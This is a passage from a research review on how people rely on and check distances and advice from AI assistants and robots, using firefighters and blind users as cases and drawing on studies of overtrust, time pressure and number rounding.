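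The chatbot study doesn't fit that account well. Its time limit cut unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%, yet reliance on wrong answers didn't rise. This may be because participants had to open the chatbot and wait for a reply while the countdown ran, whereas advice that appears beside a puzzle takes no effort to get. They used the chatbot slightly less often under pressure (49.9% of problems, compared with 53.9%). But Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that people planning simulated missile strikes called on the automation more often under time pressure, without significantly changing how they solved the problem.

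The stage at which time runs out could also matter. Swaroop and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Cao and colleagues that limited time at two stages separately. Less time to study the problem before a first answer did not consistently raise reliance, while less time to reconsider after seeing the advice usually lowered it. Together, these results suggest that a deadline makes people more likely to keep the answer they already have, which raises reliance if that answer came from the AI.

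This is an inference from experiments that differ in many other ways, and no single study has tested it. It predicts that time pressure will make a firefighter rely more on a distance the assistant announces unprompted as the firefighter enters a room, and less on one that requires asking and waiting 30 seconds. It could hold even if hurry doesn't strengthen anchoring itself, and time limits did not strengthen anchoring in the river-length experiment or its companion studies.

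All of these deadlines were mild compared with those in a fire. Someone who was too slow on every timed hotel review lost $4 in bonuses, and the puzzle study offered $3 to the best performer in each group. A robot evacuation study, covered in the next section, came closer to real danger by simulating an emergency.

### Penalties, rewards and "I don't know"

Someone who can't judge a distance can also decline to guess. In the four steps of checking, that means stopping before the decision and admitting that the evidence isn't good enough. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether access to an AI changes how often people do this. The experiments gave 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer.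 The researchers chose questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

In some conditions, participants gained $0.10 for a correct answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows how often people declined.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
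| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In the first four experiments, people chose whether to ask the AI. In experiment 4, the advice appeared automatically, and the effect was about the same. Without payment for accuracy, people were right on 27.5% of the questions without AI and 9.2% with it. Some must have abandoned answers they would have got right alone. People were also far more confident with AI. In experiment 2, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it.

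Payment helped a little. When people could choose whether to ask the AI, payment reduced how often they asked, from about 5.4 times out of six to 4.9 in experiment 2 and from 5.3 to 4.5 in experiment 3. Among people with AI available, payment raised the share of correct answers by 5 to 7 percentage points in each of the last three experiments. They also declined more often when paid in experiments 3 and 4, but still far less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but none of the three experiments supported this.

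People lost a lot, relative to the sums involved, by answering instead of declining. If the published rates are shares of all six questions, people in experiment 4 who were paid for accuracy and saw the AI's advice lost about 39 cents on average, while those without it lost about 4. Under this payment rule, people should answer only when they are more than 50% sure. At the confidence levels reported in experiment 2, answering was a sensible bet, so the mistake was believing the AI. Nobody had told them that the questions were chosen to make the model fail, and most people's experience of AI assistants would not have led them to expect six wrong answers in a row.

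Payment and immediate feedback can make people reject more of a chatbot's wrong answers. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, 450 people solved reasoning problems with the unreliable chatbot. Some earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people who had neither payment nor feedback. They also accepted its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment didn't test payment and feedback separately, and a firefighter rarely learns the true distance in time to use it for the next reading.

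People in the film experiments had no deadline and could decline without penalty. A firefighter searching for a victim loses time by saying "I can't tell yet", which gives them a reason to accept the number even when they doubt it. Neither the film experiments nor the timed ones combined a deadline with the option to decline, so it is unknown how often people would use that option when every second matters.

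## Why trust stays the same when the system errs

Time pressure can explain why a firefighter accepts one wrong distance, but over a day of readings the firefighter should have chances to learn how far off the assistant tends to be and adjust their trust to match. That adjustment depends largely on which errors the firefighter can see. In several experiments where a robot failed in plain view, people's trust in it fell within minutes, but a reading that is 25 centimetres short gives almost no sign that it is wrong. Visibility doesn't explain why people in a staged fire followed a robot they had already seen fail.

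### From an error to a change of trust

An error lowers trust only if the user notices it, blames it on the assistant and remembers it when the next reading arrives. Suppose the assistant puts a victim at 3.02 metres and the firefighter finds the victim at 6 metres. The firefighter has noticed the error but may decide that the victim crawled away, or that smoke caused a one-off camera error. Even a firefighter who blames the assistant may not think of the episode an hour later in another building.

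A simple rule, meant only as an illustration, shows how much depends on noticing:

new trust = old trust + k × q × (observed performance − old trust)

Trust here is the share of readings, from 0 to 1, that the user expects to be good enough to act on. The learning rate k is how far one observed outcome moves that expectation, and q is the chance that the user sees the outcome. If the user blames an error on something else or soon forgets it, k is low.

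Suppose trust starts at 0.9, only 60% of the readings are good enough, and k is 0.2. If a user sees every outcome, trust falls to an average of 0.63 after ten readings. If the user sees one outcome in twenty, it averages 0.87 after ten readings and 0.78 after fifty. If the user sees no outcomes (q = 0), trust stays at 0.9 however good or bad the assistant is. Trust can therefore stay the same even when the user is neither stubborn nor biased.

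People may count outcomes they can't see as successes, whereas the rule assumes they ignore them. If 40% of the readings are bad and the user catches half of those, the assistant seems right 80% of the time. Trust then settles near 0.8 instead of 0.6, even though the user has responded to every error they noticed.

### Errors too small to notice

Users can often compare a reading only with their own estimate. In the robot experiment described earlier, unaided guesses of the distance to the manikin had a standard deviation of 0.94 metres. The table shows how often a user whose guesses vary that much would find a large gap between their guess and the assistant's figure, assuming the guesses follow a bell curve centred on the true distance.

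| Error in the assistant's reading | Chance of a gap over 0.94 m | Chance of a gap over 1.88 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 5% |
| 0.25 m | 33% | 5% |
| 1 m | 54% | 18% |
| 2 m | 87% | 55% |
| 3 m | 99% | 88% |

A reading that is off by 25 centimetres looks suspicious hardly more often than a correct one. An error of 2 metres is easier to notice, but how reliably users catch it depends on how suspicious they are. A user who looks again whenever the reading differs from their own estimate by more than 0.94 metres will catch 87% of these errors, but will also doubt about a third of the correct readings. If the threshold is 1.88 metres instead, the user will seldom doubt a correct reading but will miss nearly half of the 2-metre errors.

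Repeated use reveals a consistent error only slowly. If every reading were 25 centimetres short, the user would need about 57 comparisons before the average gap was twice its standard error. Even that assumes the user's own guesses are right on average, but the participants' average guess put the manikin 2.64 metres away when it was 3.22 metres away. The assistant probably told them roughly 2.97 metres. To someone with that impression, this would have seemed 33 centimetres too long, although it was 25 centimetres too short, and a correct reading would have seemed even further off.

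Responders seldom learn the true distance afterwards. A firefighter who walks up to the victim will discover an error of 3 metres but has no reason to check for one of 25 centimetres, and an operator who stays outside while a robot searches may never go to the victim. Judging by how such searches work, q is probably close to zero for small errors.

Small errors usually do little harm, so it may not matter much that users keep trusting the assistant after them. It matters more if a user takes a long run of slightly wrong readings as proof that the assistant is accurate to the centimetre, because the user then sees less reason to check the next reading, which may be of the wrong object.

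### A staged fire

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after watching it perform badly. Most of the 42 volunteers were college students, and none knew the study's true purpose, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). A brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led them to a conference room.

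In the main experiment, the robot took an efficient route to the conference room for 13 of the 26 participants. For the other 13, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. Participants then filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article with the door closed. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.

When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs. Its white arms pointed to an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot, although the doorway they had come in through was in another direction and marked with exit signs.

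The researchers then tested worse failures on 16 more people. Wagner's slides on the project, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, list three conditions: a broken robot, an immobilised robot (five people) and a robot that gave incorrect guidance (six people). In the last condition, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Some people still followed its directions, although furniture blocked the way.

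Robinette said in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) that 37 of the study's 42 participants followed the robot, two waited beside it for more instructions and three left by the marked exit. Everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, so the five who didn't must have been among the 16 people in the extra conditions. A later article by the same group gives a slightly different count, in which only two people left on their own.

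*Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, in The Christian Science Monitor, quotes the original paper's conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must either always work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. The second option would help with a robot that can detect that it is lost. But an assistant that has measured the door frame instead of the victim may detect no error, because the reading itself is valid.

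The robot gave directions, not numbers, so the experiment can't show whether exact figures make trust harder to lose. Participants also had little room to show a partial loss of trust, because they had to choose between two exits, whereas a user given a distance can move their own estimate partway towards it. Someone whose confidence in the robot fell from 95% to 60% would still have had reason to follow it, and would have looked the same as someone whose confidence hadn't changed. The result is therefore better evidence that reliance stayed the same than that trust did. The group that saw the robot get lost had 13 people, so the true rate of following could be as low as about 75%.

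### Why people followed a robot that had failed

The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure, which people were more likely to trust under the time pressure of an emergency. In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) later considered several other explanations and were less sure that the experiment had measured trust.

Most participants reported that they had recognised the robot's earlier mistake, but they may not have thought it relevant. A robot that loses its way to a meeting room could still find the exits, particularly if it is labelled as an emergency guide. The firefighter could likewise trust the assistant's answer about a victim if its last error was about a chair.

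Others may not have felt at risk. Several dismissed the danger as part of the experiment, and some said they saw and smelled the smoke but didn't feel in immediate danger. Participants also gave the emergency low scores for realism. If they thought nothing could happen to them, they risked little by following the robot to find out what the researchers wanted. However, people followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic.

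Many participants looked almost entirely at the robot and didn't notice the exit sign. Someone who sees no other option would follow the robot even after losing all trust in it. Wagner and colleagues accept that it is "open to debate" whether trust was involved in such decisions. When they asked people directly, 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but the researchers suspect that people inferred their trust from what they had just done.

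A study by Booth and colleagues, which Wagner and colleagues also describe, shows that people can cooperate with a robot even when they don't trust it. The robot stood outside a locked student dormitory and asked people to let it in. Of the 15 people who thought it might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in.

### The same robot in a simulation

The staged fire's result is especially surprising because the same researchers had found the opposite in a simulation. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) had online participants follow a simulated robot to a meeting room in a virtual office. A fire alarm then sounded, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. They could follow the robot to an unmarked exit or take a marked exit about as far away.

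| | Simulated office | Real building |
|---|---|---|
| Followed after efficient guidance | 71% of 56 people | 13 of 13 |
| Followed after circuitous guidance | 24% of 58 people | 13 of 13 |
| Between the guidance and the emergency | A question on whether the robot had guided them well | A survey about robots and a magazine article |
| Source of urgency | A 30-second countdown | Smoke and an alarm |

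In the simulation, about two thirds fewer people followed the robot after it took one roundabout trip. Time pressure can't explain the difference by itself, because the simulation also had a countdown on the screen. Stress is a more likely explanation, since a countdown on a home computer is unlikely to frighten anyone. Having a real machine present may also matter. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when the robot appeared on a video link. A voice in a firefighter's headphones is more like the video link, but the firefighter is in real danger.

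Memory could also explain part of the gap. The online participants had to judge the robot's guidance immediately before the alarm, which kept the mistake in mind. Those in the real building read the article between the robot's mistake and the alarm. This is an inference from the two procedures, which differed in too many ways to test it.

In the simulation, a robot that had guided people badly could also regain followers easily. It apologised for the slow trip or promised to do better, either right after the trip or during the emergency. The early messages made no significant difference, but the late ones raised the share of people who followed the robot to about the efficient robot's level. The late message worked significantly better than the early one for promises (p = 0.003) but not for apologies (p = 0.089). The message groups are also somewhat selected, because Robinette and colleagues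 excluded people who couldn't recall what the robot had told them.

Another late message was "This exit is closer." It also got participants to follow the robot again, although the exit was about as far away as the marked one, and they didn't try to check. For the firefighter, this may be the most worrying result. People who had just seen the robot waste their time accepted a claim about distance with no number in it, because it came just when they had to choose.

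### When trust falls

People do lose trust in a system when they see it fail and can't attribute the failure to anything else. Wagner and colleagues cite a review of 11 articles in which Hancock and colleagues found that a robot's performance was the factor most strongly associated with trust in it.

*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tracked changes in trust as 38 people played a 20-minute firefighting game with a robot teammate. Players rated their trust in the robot nine times, on a scale from 1 to 10. Halfway through, the robot declined to help with a fire for 30 seconds. Half of the players got only the message "I'm busy." The others learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. The robot then helped as before.

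| Average rating | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| In the game, before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| In the game, just after the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| In the game, at the end | 6.21 | 7.89 |
| Trust questionnaire before the game | 70.59 | 72.20 |
| Trust questionnaire after the game | 64.24 | 66.41 |

The explanation did not reduce the initial loss of trust, but by the end, players who received it had regained almost all the trust they had lost, while the others had regained about half. The two groups' final ratings differed significantly (p = 0.026).

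These averages don't fit a single learning rate. In the "I'm busy" group, trust fell 54% of the way to the lowest possible score after one refusal, then recovered only about 16% of the remaining loss with each rating. With the explanation, it recovered about 63% each time. The illustrative rule would need a higher k for failures than for successes, and a k for recovery that depends on what people think caused the failure. Other studies cited by Webb and colleagues also found that trust falls faster than it grows.

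The robot in the game, though, declined a request for a good reason rather than making a mistake, and every player knew at once that it had declined. Nothing tells a user that a distance is wrong. Players also answered the on-screen question about trust immediately after the refusal, which may have exaggerated the drop by inviting them to react to it.

Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024), in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, found a loss of trust outside a computer game. In their experiment, 22 people, including one firefighter and one police officer, searched a large room for imagined gas leaks with two rovers. For half of them, the rovers stopped responding for three minutes. Those participants reported significantly less trust at the end than those whose rovers had responded throughout. Their tablets had warned of a "possible communications problem", so people may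 trust a robot less even when a message suggests another cause. The failure was again obvious, because anyone who called a rover saw that it was unavailable.

A single visible failure can also lower trust too far. If an assistant is usually accurate to half a metre but once measures a door frame by mistake, a firefighter who then ignores it will make larger errors overall on the following readings than one who keeps accepting them, as the weighting example in the first section showed. Because small errors go unnoticed and obvious ones are rare, users could trust the assistant too much for months and then too little just after an obvious error.

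### Errors that leave some people unmoved

In *Do Mistakes Matter?*, Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson (2024) had personal-care robots make deliberate errors while helping younger and older adults. Ten younger adults (median age 26) had one robot wipe shaving cream off their leg and another feed them with a spoon. Nine older adults (median age 83) did only the feeding task. In each task, three trials went well, and the next six included three errors. In the worst feeding error, the robot flung food at the participant.

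The younger adults' trust fell in both tasks once the errors began. It stayed down with the feeding robot but returned almost to its starting level with the bathing robot, although that robot was still making errors. Wald and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the bathing errors as less severe.

The older adults' trust did not change significantly. When the researchers asked whether the robot had performed as expected, four of the nine older adults reported errors, compared with eight of nine younger adults for the same robot. Under the illustrative rule, the older adults' trust would stay steady because fewer of them noticed the errors. But food landing on one's clothes is hard to overlook, and some may have seen the errors without thinking them worth mentioning. When the older adults talked about using or buying the robot, they mostly discussed other things, such as whether a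 person would accept being fed by a machine.

The change in trust did not differ significantly between the two age groups, so the comparison by Wald and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that the older adults' trust was more resilient. Half of the younger adults had worked with robots and none of the older ones had, so any real difference could be due to experience rather than age. A sample of 19 people is also too small to show that older responders ignore mistakes.

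People also differ in their trust when they see every outcome. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, had 130 people look for threats in drone photographs with an automated detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time. After each of 100 ten-second trials, participants learned whether the detector had been right and then rated their trust in it. q was therefore practically 1, far higher than a firefighter can expect.

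Trust followed three patterns. Bayesian decision makers adjusted their trust roughly in line with the evidence. Oscillators' ratings swung widely. Disbelievers had very low trust in the detector and were the least likely to follow its recommendations without checking the pictures. Feedback therefore doesn't guarantee that trust will match accuracy, although without it, a match is largely luck.

Trust can also fall while reliance continues. In an earlier maze experiment described by Wagner and colleagues, participants could earn a $1 bonus for getting out quickly. After a robot guided them badly, many said they trusted it less but used it again in the next maze. Their comments suggested that they thought a poor guide was better than none. When the researchers presented the maze as an emergency in which a character had to survive, use of the robot fell by 50% after a failure, compared with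 30% when participants were offered the bonus.

### When steady trust is a mistake and when it isn't

Trust may seem to stay the same because it was measured too few times. Chung and Yang point out that researchers long took "snapshots" of trust, usually before or after an experiment. In the firefighting game, measuring trust only at the start and end would have missed nearly all of the fall and recovery in the group that got an explanation.

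Scores on the longer questionnaire in that study fell by about six points in both groups, whereas the ratings during the game ended much lower only in the group without an explanation. Using only the questionnaire would therefore have hidden the study's main finding. The questionnaire's falls of 6.35 and 5.79 points are too similar to be evidence that the explanation helped, although Webb and colleagues stress that the fall was significant without the explanation (p = 0.047) and not significant with it (p = 0.090).

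A single rating can also average over situations that call for very different levels of trust. At the lowest reliability in Chung and Yang's experiment, the detector was right 62% of the time overall. The published counts imply that its "Danger" alerts were right only 8 of 44 times (18%), while its "Clear" messages were right 54 of 56 times (96%). A participant with moderate trust in the detector as a whole would have trusted the "Danger" alerts too much and the "Clear" messages too little. A depth camera that is accurate on a plain wall but metres off at a glass door creates the same problem.

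Steady trust can also be correct. Someone who starts with no opinion about an assistant can estimate its reliability with a standard formula:

expected reliability = (good readings seen + 1) / (all readings seen + 2)

After four good readings, the estimate is 5/6, or 83%, and one bad reading lowers it to 71%. After fifty good readings, it is 98%, and one bad reading lowers it only to 96%. A user who has seen fifty good readings is therefore right to lose only a little trust after a bad one, because one failure is weak evidence against fifty successes. The estimate applies only to readings like those already seen, so a good record in clear air is a poor guide to accuracy in smoke.

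The formula counts only readings whose accuracy the user has found out, which is where justified trust differs from static trust. A firefighter who has heard fifty distances, checked two and found both accurate should expect about 75% of the readings to be accurate. The other 48 provide almost no information about whether the assistant was right, though they may feel like experience with it.

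## How responders and blind users treat machine distances in practice

Researchers know little about how often people check the distances machines give them in real use. Emergency responders and blind people both have practical reasons to ask a machine how far away something is, and most of those interviewed describe themselves as careful. In some field exercises, firefighters have been slow to hand control to robots. But this work did not record whether anyone believed a particular wrong distance, so it is better evidence of how people regard machines than of how they would use a precise figure such as "3.02 metres".

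### What responders say they need

*First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Betta and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 responders in eight countries, including firefighters, medical staff and commanders. It asked about "semantic" information, which is what a robot's software works out about a scene, such as what an object is, where it is relative to other things and how dangerous it is. The 20 respondents who gave a figure said this information must be, on average, 74.6% accurate for them to trust it and 67.8% accurate for them to find it useful. Most required at least as much accuracy for trust as for usefulness, so some would apparently use information they didn't fully trust.

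A percentage suits questions with right and wrong answers, such as what an object is. For a distance, the percentage depends on how large an error still counts as correct. The table compares the responders' two thresholds with the assistant in the earlier examples, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres.

| Largest error that counts as correct | Correct readings | Meets the 67.8% bar for usefulness | Meets the 74.6% bar for trust |
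|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 16% | No | No |
| 0.5 m | 68% | Just | No |
| 1 m | 95% | Yes | Yes |

The percentage also doesn't show how far off the incorrect readings are. If readings within half a metre counted as correct, the depth camera that Chen and colleagues tested would probably meet the responders' threshold for trust, even though it was off by several metres in hard scenes. The direction of an error can matter too. One respondent stressed the distance to hazards such as a gas tank, where overestimating by a metre is more dangerous than underestimating by a metre.

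The two people who gave no figure came closer to describing what a distance reading needs. One would accept any level of accuracy as long as responders knew how reliable the information was. The other said the required accuracy depends on the situation, and such sensors should do better than human perception.

Even a well-defined threshold would protect responders only if they could tell whether a system met it. Someone who requires 75% accuracy would trust the assistant in the previous section's example, which seemed right 80% of the time but was right only 60%.

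### Drones in two fire exercises

In *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones*, Li, Katsiuba and colleagues (2024) had firefighters work with drones before asking for their views. In autumn 2022, 67 volunteer firefighters in two Swiss towns took part in simulated building and forest fires. Two drones surveyed the scene, searched for victims, lit up places with a spotlight and gave spoken instructions to bystanders. Participants thought the drones were autonomous, but hidden pilots were flying them.

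The researchers held 50 interviews afterwards, half with members of the fire departments and the rest with bystanders and people playing victims. Several firefighters said a drone shouldn't be their only source of information, and they wanted to combine its data with information they could check themselves. One worried that people would become too reliant on drones or misinterpret their data. Another imagined crews hearing that a drone had found nothing and accepting this without looking again. A commander said he would never take a drone on a real mission without first practising with it ten times.

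During the exercises, though, crews acted on what the drones showed them. One drone officer, who watched the video and relayed information to the commander, said the early information let them send people where they were needed. Firefighters also reported finding victims faster with the drone's lights to guide them. They could still have been sincere about their caution, because a light above a victim is much easier to check than a spoken distance. The light marks the place itself, so a crew that gets there learns at once whether anyone is there.

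The drones also had human pilots and no planted errors, so following them was sensible. The exercises can't show what the firefighters would have done if a drone had lit up the wrong place.

For *Firefighting with Drone Assistance*, Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues (2025) interviewed firefighting professionals in Thailand, who often preferred to get updates from a dedicated drone pilot rather than directly from an autonomous drone. The researchers' position paper, *Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones*, gives examples. One coordinator said that alerts from a drone's sensors can be ambiguous, and that the team then waits for a human pilot to confirm them. A firefighter preferred a call from a human operator because an automated audio alert might leave out crucial context. The position paper doesn't report how many people held these views.

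A pilot watching the video may notice that the camera has measured the distance to a door frame instead of the victim. But a pilot who only reads "3.02 metres" from a screen passes the error on to the firefighter. The firefighter may trust the figure more when a person says it, since listeners tend to take exact figures from a person as a sign of knowledge. This is an inference, because the interviews were not about distances.

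### Firefighters who drove the robot themselves

Reluctance to rely on robots has a longer history. The news story *Robot to Human* (Laursen, 2013) described an exercise in Montelibretti, Italy, in which teams of firefighters sent a rover into a smoke-filled highway tunnel. The rover could find its own way through the wreckage while they watched its video for victims, but most of the time they took manual control once it was a few metres inside. Geert-Jan Kruijff, an AI researcher who advised on the exercise, thought they should have concentrated on the search. He also cited an operator at the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011 who refused to use a robot's autonomous navigation and got the robot tangled in its network cable.

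The exercise appears to have been part of NIFTi, a European project on rescue robots. *Usage of Autonomy Features in USAR Human-Robot Teams* (Larochelle, Kruijff and van Diggelen, 2013) reports that firefighters in the project's 40-minute missions drove manually three times as much as they used any level of autonomy. This was partly by preference, since an overview by Kruijff (2014) reports that firefighters in the project's scenarios could choose how to operate the ground robot.

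*Measuring User Behavior in a Complex USAR Team Evaluation* (Smets, Neerincx and Looije, 2012) reports robot collisions for six firefighters in a tunnel scenario. Three had robots without autonomous functions and had 5, 7 and 10 collisions. Of the three with autonomous functions, one often steered by voice and had 6 collisions, while the other two still drove mostly by hand and had 17 and 19. Manual driving alone can't explain the extra collisions, because the firefighters who had to drive by hand had far fewer. With only six people, differences in skill could explain the whole pattern.

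It is also uncertain whether the firefighters relied on the robots too little. Larochelle and colleagues say that reliability, trust and transparency all needed improvement before users would delegate control. If the autonomy was unreliable, taking over was reasonable. A more recent report on a field exercise, *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022), also describes emergency organisations as often sceptical of autonomous systems and recommends introducing autonomy gradually. It found that demands on the operator's attention were the main cause of poorer performance. Doing everything by hand adds to those demands.

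A firefighter who won't let the rover steer itself could still believe every distance on its screen. If those distances were accurate, rejecting them would leave the firefighter with worse estimates, since participants in the mixed-reality experiment were typically off by more than a metre when they judged distances from video alone.

### How blind users check an assistant

Firefighters in thick smoke can't easily compare a stated distance with what they see, and blind people face this problem every day. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 blind users of Be My AI, a feature of the Be My Eyes app that describes photographs and answers questions about them. Four were totally blind and seven legally blind. They completed 55 interactions in a laboratory and recorded another 363 in diaries over ten days, then discussed them in interviews.

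Participants trusted the assistant less for locating things than for other tasks. They were cautious about using it for navigation and judging distances, especially under time pressure. One didn't trust it for getting from one area to another, and another said she couldn't rely on it for measurements. A third wouldn't use it in the street because it would distract her from her surroundings.

The blind users checked locations mainly by touch. Some walked up to an object and touched it. One woman used her cane to find an exit door and described the process as trial and error, in which she had to work out whether the app was right or she had made a mistake. Touch is a strong check because it doesn't depend on the camera or the model. But it works only within reach, and a firefighter may need the distance to decide whether to approach at all.

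Some participants accepted wrong answers that were difficult to check, mostly when the assistant read text with a complicated layout, such as microwave controls. The same people could therefore be careful with one kind of answer and trusting with another, depending partly on how easily they could check it.

The study contains little evidence about exact distances, because the assistant usually avoided giving them. When one participant asked how deep the snow was "if you were to guess", it still wouldn't estimate. Participants may have been wary because the assistant gave them so little usable information, rather than because it had given them wrong figures. Another assistant might give figures more readily. As described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 answered every question about objects it had never seen.

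Evidence from hurried use is also limited. Participants said they were not in a hurry in 84.8% of the diary interactions, so they were in a hurry in at most 55. The evidence that they are cautious under time pressure therefore comes largely from what they said about such situations. Some wanted a "hurry" setting that gave only the bare minimum, such as whether a shirt was free of stains. For a distance, the bare minimum would probably be the number without any warning about its reliability.

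### Why asking again proves little

One participant asked about colours several times, particularly blacks, greys and navy blues, to check whether the answer stayed the same. She also trusted the assistant's identification of objects more when its answers were consistent. The study doesn't report anyone doing this with distances, but a firefighter who doubts "3.02 metres" might well ask again.

Agreement between answers is useful only if wrong answers are less likely to repeat than right ones. Let p be the chance that the first answer is right, a the chance that the assistant repeats a right answer, and b the chance that it repeats a wrong one. After two matching answers:

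chance of being right = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose an assistant's first answer has a 60% chance of being right, and it repeats right answers 95% of the time. If it repeats wrong answers only 20% of the time, a matching second answer raises the chance that the first was right to 88%. If it repeats them 80% of the time, the chance rises only to 64%. A camera that mistakenly measures the distance to a door frame will repeat that mistake nearly every time it is pointed there, and averaging ten readings would make the distance to the frame more precise without correcting the mistake.

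A better test is to make a change whose effect is known. If the firefighter steps a metre towards the victim, the stated distance should fall by a metre. This would detect a model that repeats a common value, but not one that measures the distance to a door frame straight ahead instead of to the victim, because the firefighter has also moved a metre closer to the frame.

Asking an assistant to check a number is a weaker test when the user suggests the answer. When Be My AI gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, a participant asked whether the label said $69.99. The assistant gave correct answers after challenges of this kind, but Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had reanalyzed the picture or just repeated the suggestion. Some participants compared answers from different apps instead, which helps only if the apps don't make the same mistakes.

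### Whether caution survives an emergency

The people in these studies may not be typical. Ruan and colleagues recruited responders through their own contacts, and most had positive attitudes to robots, so other responders may be warier. Attendance at the Swiss exercises was compulsory, which avoids selecting enthusiasts, but some participants were unavailable for an interview afterwards. Most of the blind participants had used visual assistance apps before. One who was new to this kind of assistant said she had no problem trusting AI, and the researchers note that other new users have also accepted answers without checking them.

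Politeness can also distort what people say. In the laboratory, one blind participant told the assistant its description was "helpful" although she had failed to find the door from its responses alone.

The evidence on how people behave under stress is mixed. In the staged evacuation, nearly everyone followed the robot, but most were students rather than trained responders. In the Italian tunnel, firefighters showed signs of stress, such as speaking at a higher pitch, but still took control from the rover.

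One explanation for both results is that people under stress do whatever requires the least new effort. The students followed the robot in front of them, and the firefighters steered by hand. Accepting a spoken distance is easier than checking it, so firefighters who would never let a robot drive might still act on its numbers. No experiment has tested this explanation, but if it is right, firefighters' reluctance to use autonomy is weak evidence that they would not act on a wrong distance.

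### What a field test would have to record

Smets and colleagues show that researchers can take many measurements during a realistic exercise. They asked about workload every two minutes, recorded heart rate, counted collisions and had an observer log what each firefighter was doing. However, much of the facial-expression data was spoiled because the lighting was poor and participants turned away from the camera to talk to the commander.

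To test whether firefighters over-rely on an assistant's distances, researchers would need to know the true distance, the firefighter's own estimate before hearing the assistant's figure, the figure itself, and when the firefighter heard it. Asking for an estimate encourages people to compare the two numbers, so some participants should hear the assistant first. Researchers would then record whether each person looked again, asked for another reading or consulted a colleague, and what they finally did.

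Some readings would have to be wrong, by a few centimetres to several metres, with a safety officer ready to intervene. To isolate the effect of precision, half of the participants would hear "3.02 metres" and half "about 3 metres" for the same reading. Varying the time limit as well would show whether exact figures influence people more when they are rushed.

Such a test would need many more people than the exercises described here. If each person saw one wrong reading, and 30% of firefighters acted on a round figure and 50% on an exact one, researchers would need about 90 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of 180 is well over twice the number of firefighters in the two Swiss exercises combined. Giving each person several wrong readings would reduce the number needed, but anyone who noticed the first would probably be more suspicious of later ones.

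## Stating numbers so that users can judge them

Without changing an assistant's camera or model, developers can have it state distances in rounder numbers, include the likely error, or design it so that people check before they act. Researchers have tested versions of most of these remedies, but mainly with news stories, sports forecasts and medical questions, and seldom under time pressure. This section infers how their results would apply to a firefighter who hears a distance.

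Suppose a camera reads 3.0 metres and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.25 metres, roughly the typical error of the people who had depth data in the robot experiment. The table shows how often different wordings of that reading would be true if the errors followed a bell curve. By the convention described earlier, a single number counts as true if it is correct to within half a unit in its last digit.

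| Wording | Distances it allows for | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| "3.00 metres" | 2.995 to 3.005 m | 2% |
| "3.0 metres" | 2.95 to 3.05 m | 16% |
| "3 metres" | 2.5 to 3.5 m | 95% |
| "Between 2.5 and 3.5 metres" | 2.5 to 3.5 m | 95% |
| "At least 2.5 metres" | 2.5 m or more | 98% |
| "At most 3.5 metres" | 3.5 m or less | 98% |

### Rounding to the size of the error

Rounding adds a little error of its own. If the assistant rounds to steps of a fixed size, then approximately:

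variance of the rounded figure's error = variance of the reading's error + step² / 12

With an SD of 0.25 metres, rounding to the nearest half metre raises the SD by only about 4 centimetres, to 0.29 metres. Rounding to the nearest metre raises it to 0.38 metres.

People may remember and use a rounded number better than an exact one. Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022), in *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, had 1,047 people read three short news extracts with two important numbers in each. Half saw exact figures, such as 41,282 university applicants, and half saw figures rounded to one leading digit, such as 40,000. Everyone then tried to recall the numbers and use them in a calculation, such as the percentage of applicants who got in. The researchers scored both groups against the exact figures, which put the round-number group at a disadvantage.

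| Measure | Saw exact numbers | Saw round numbers |
|---|---|---|
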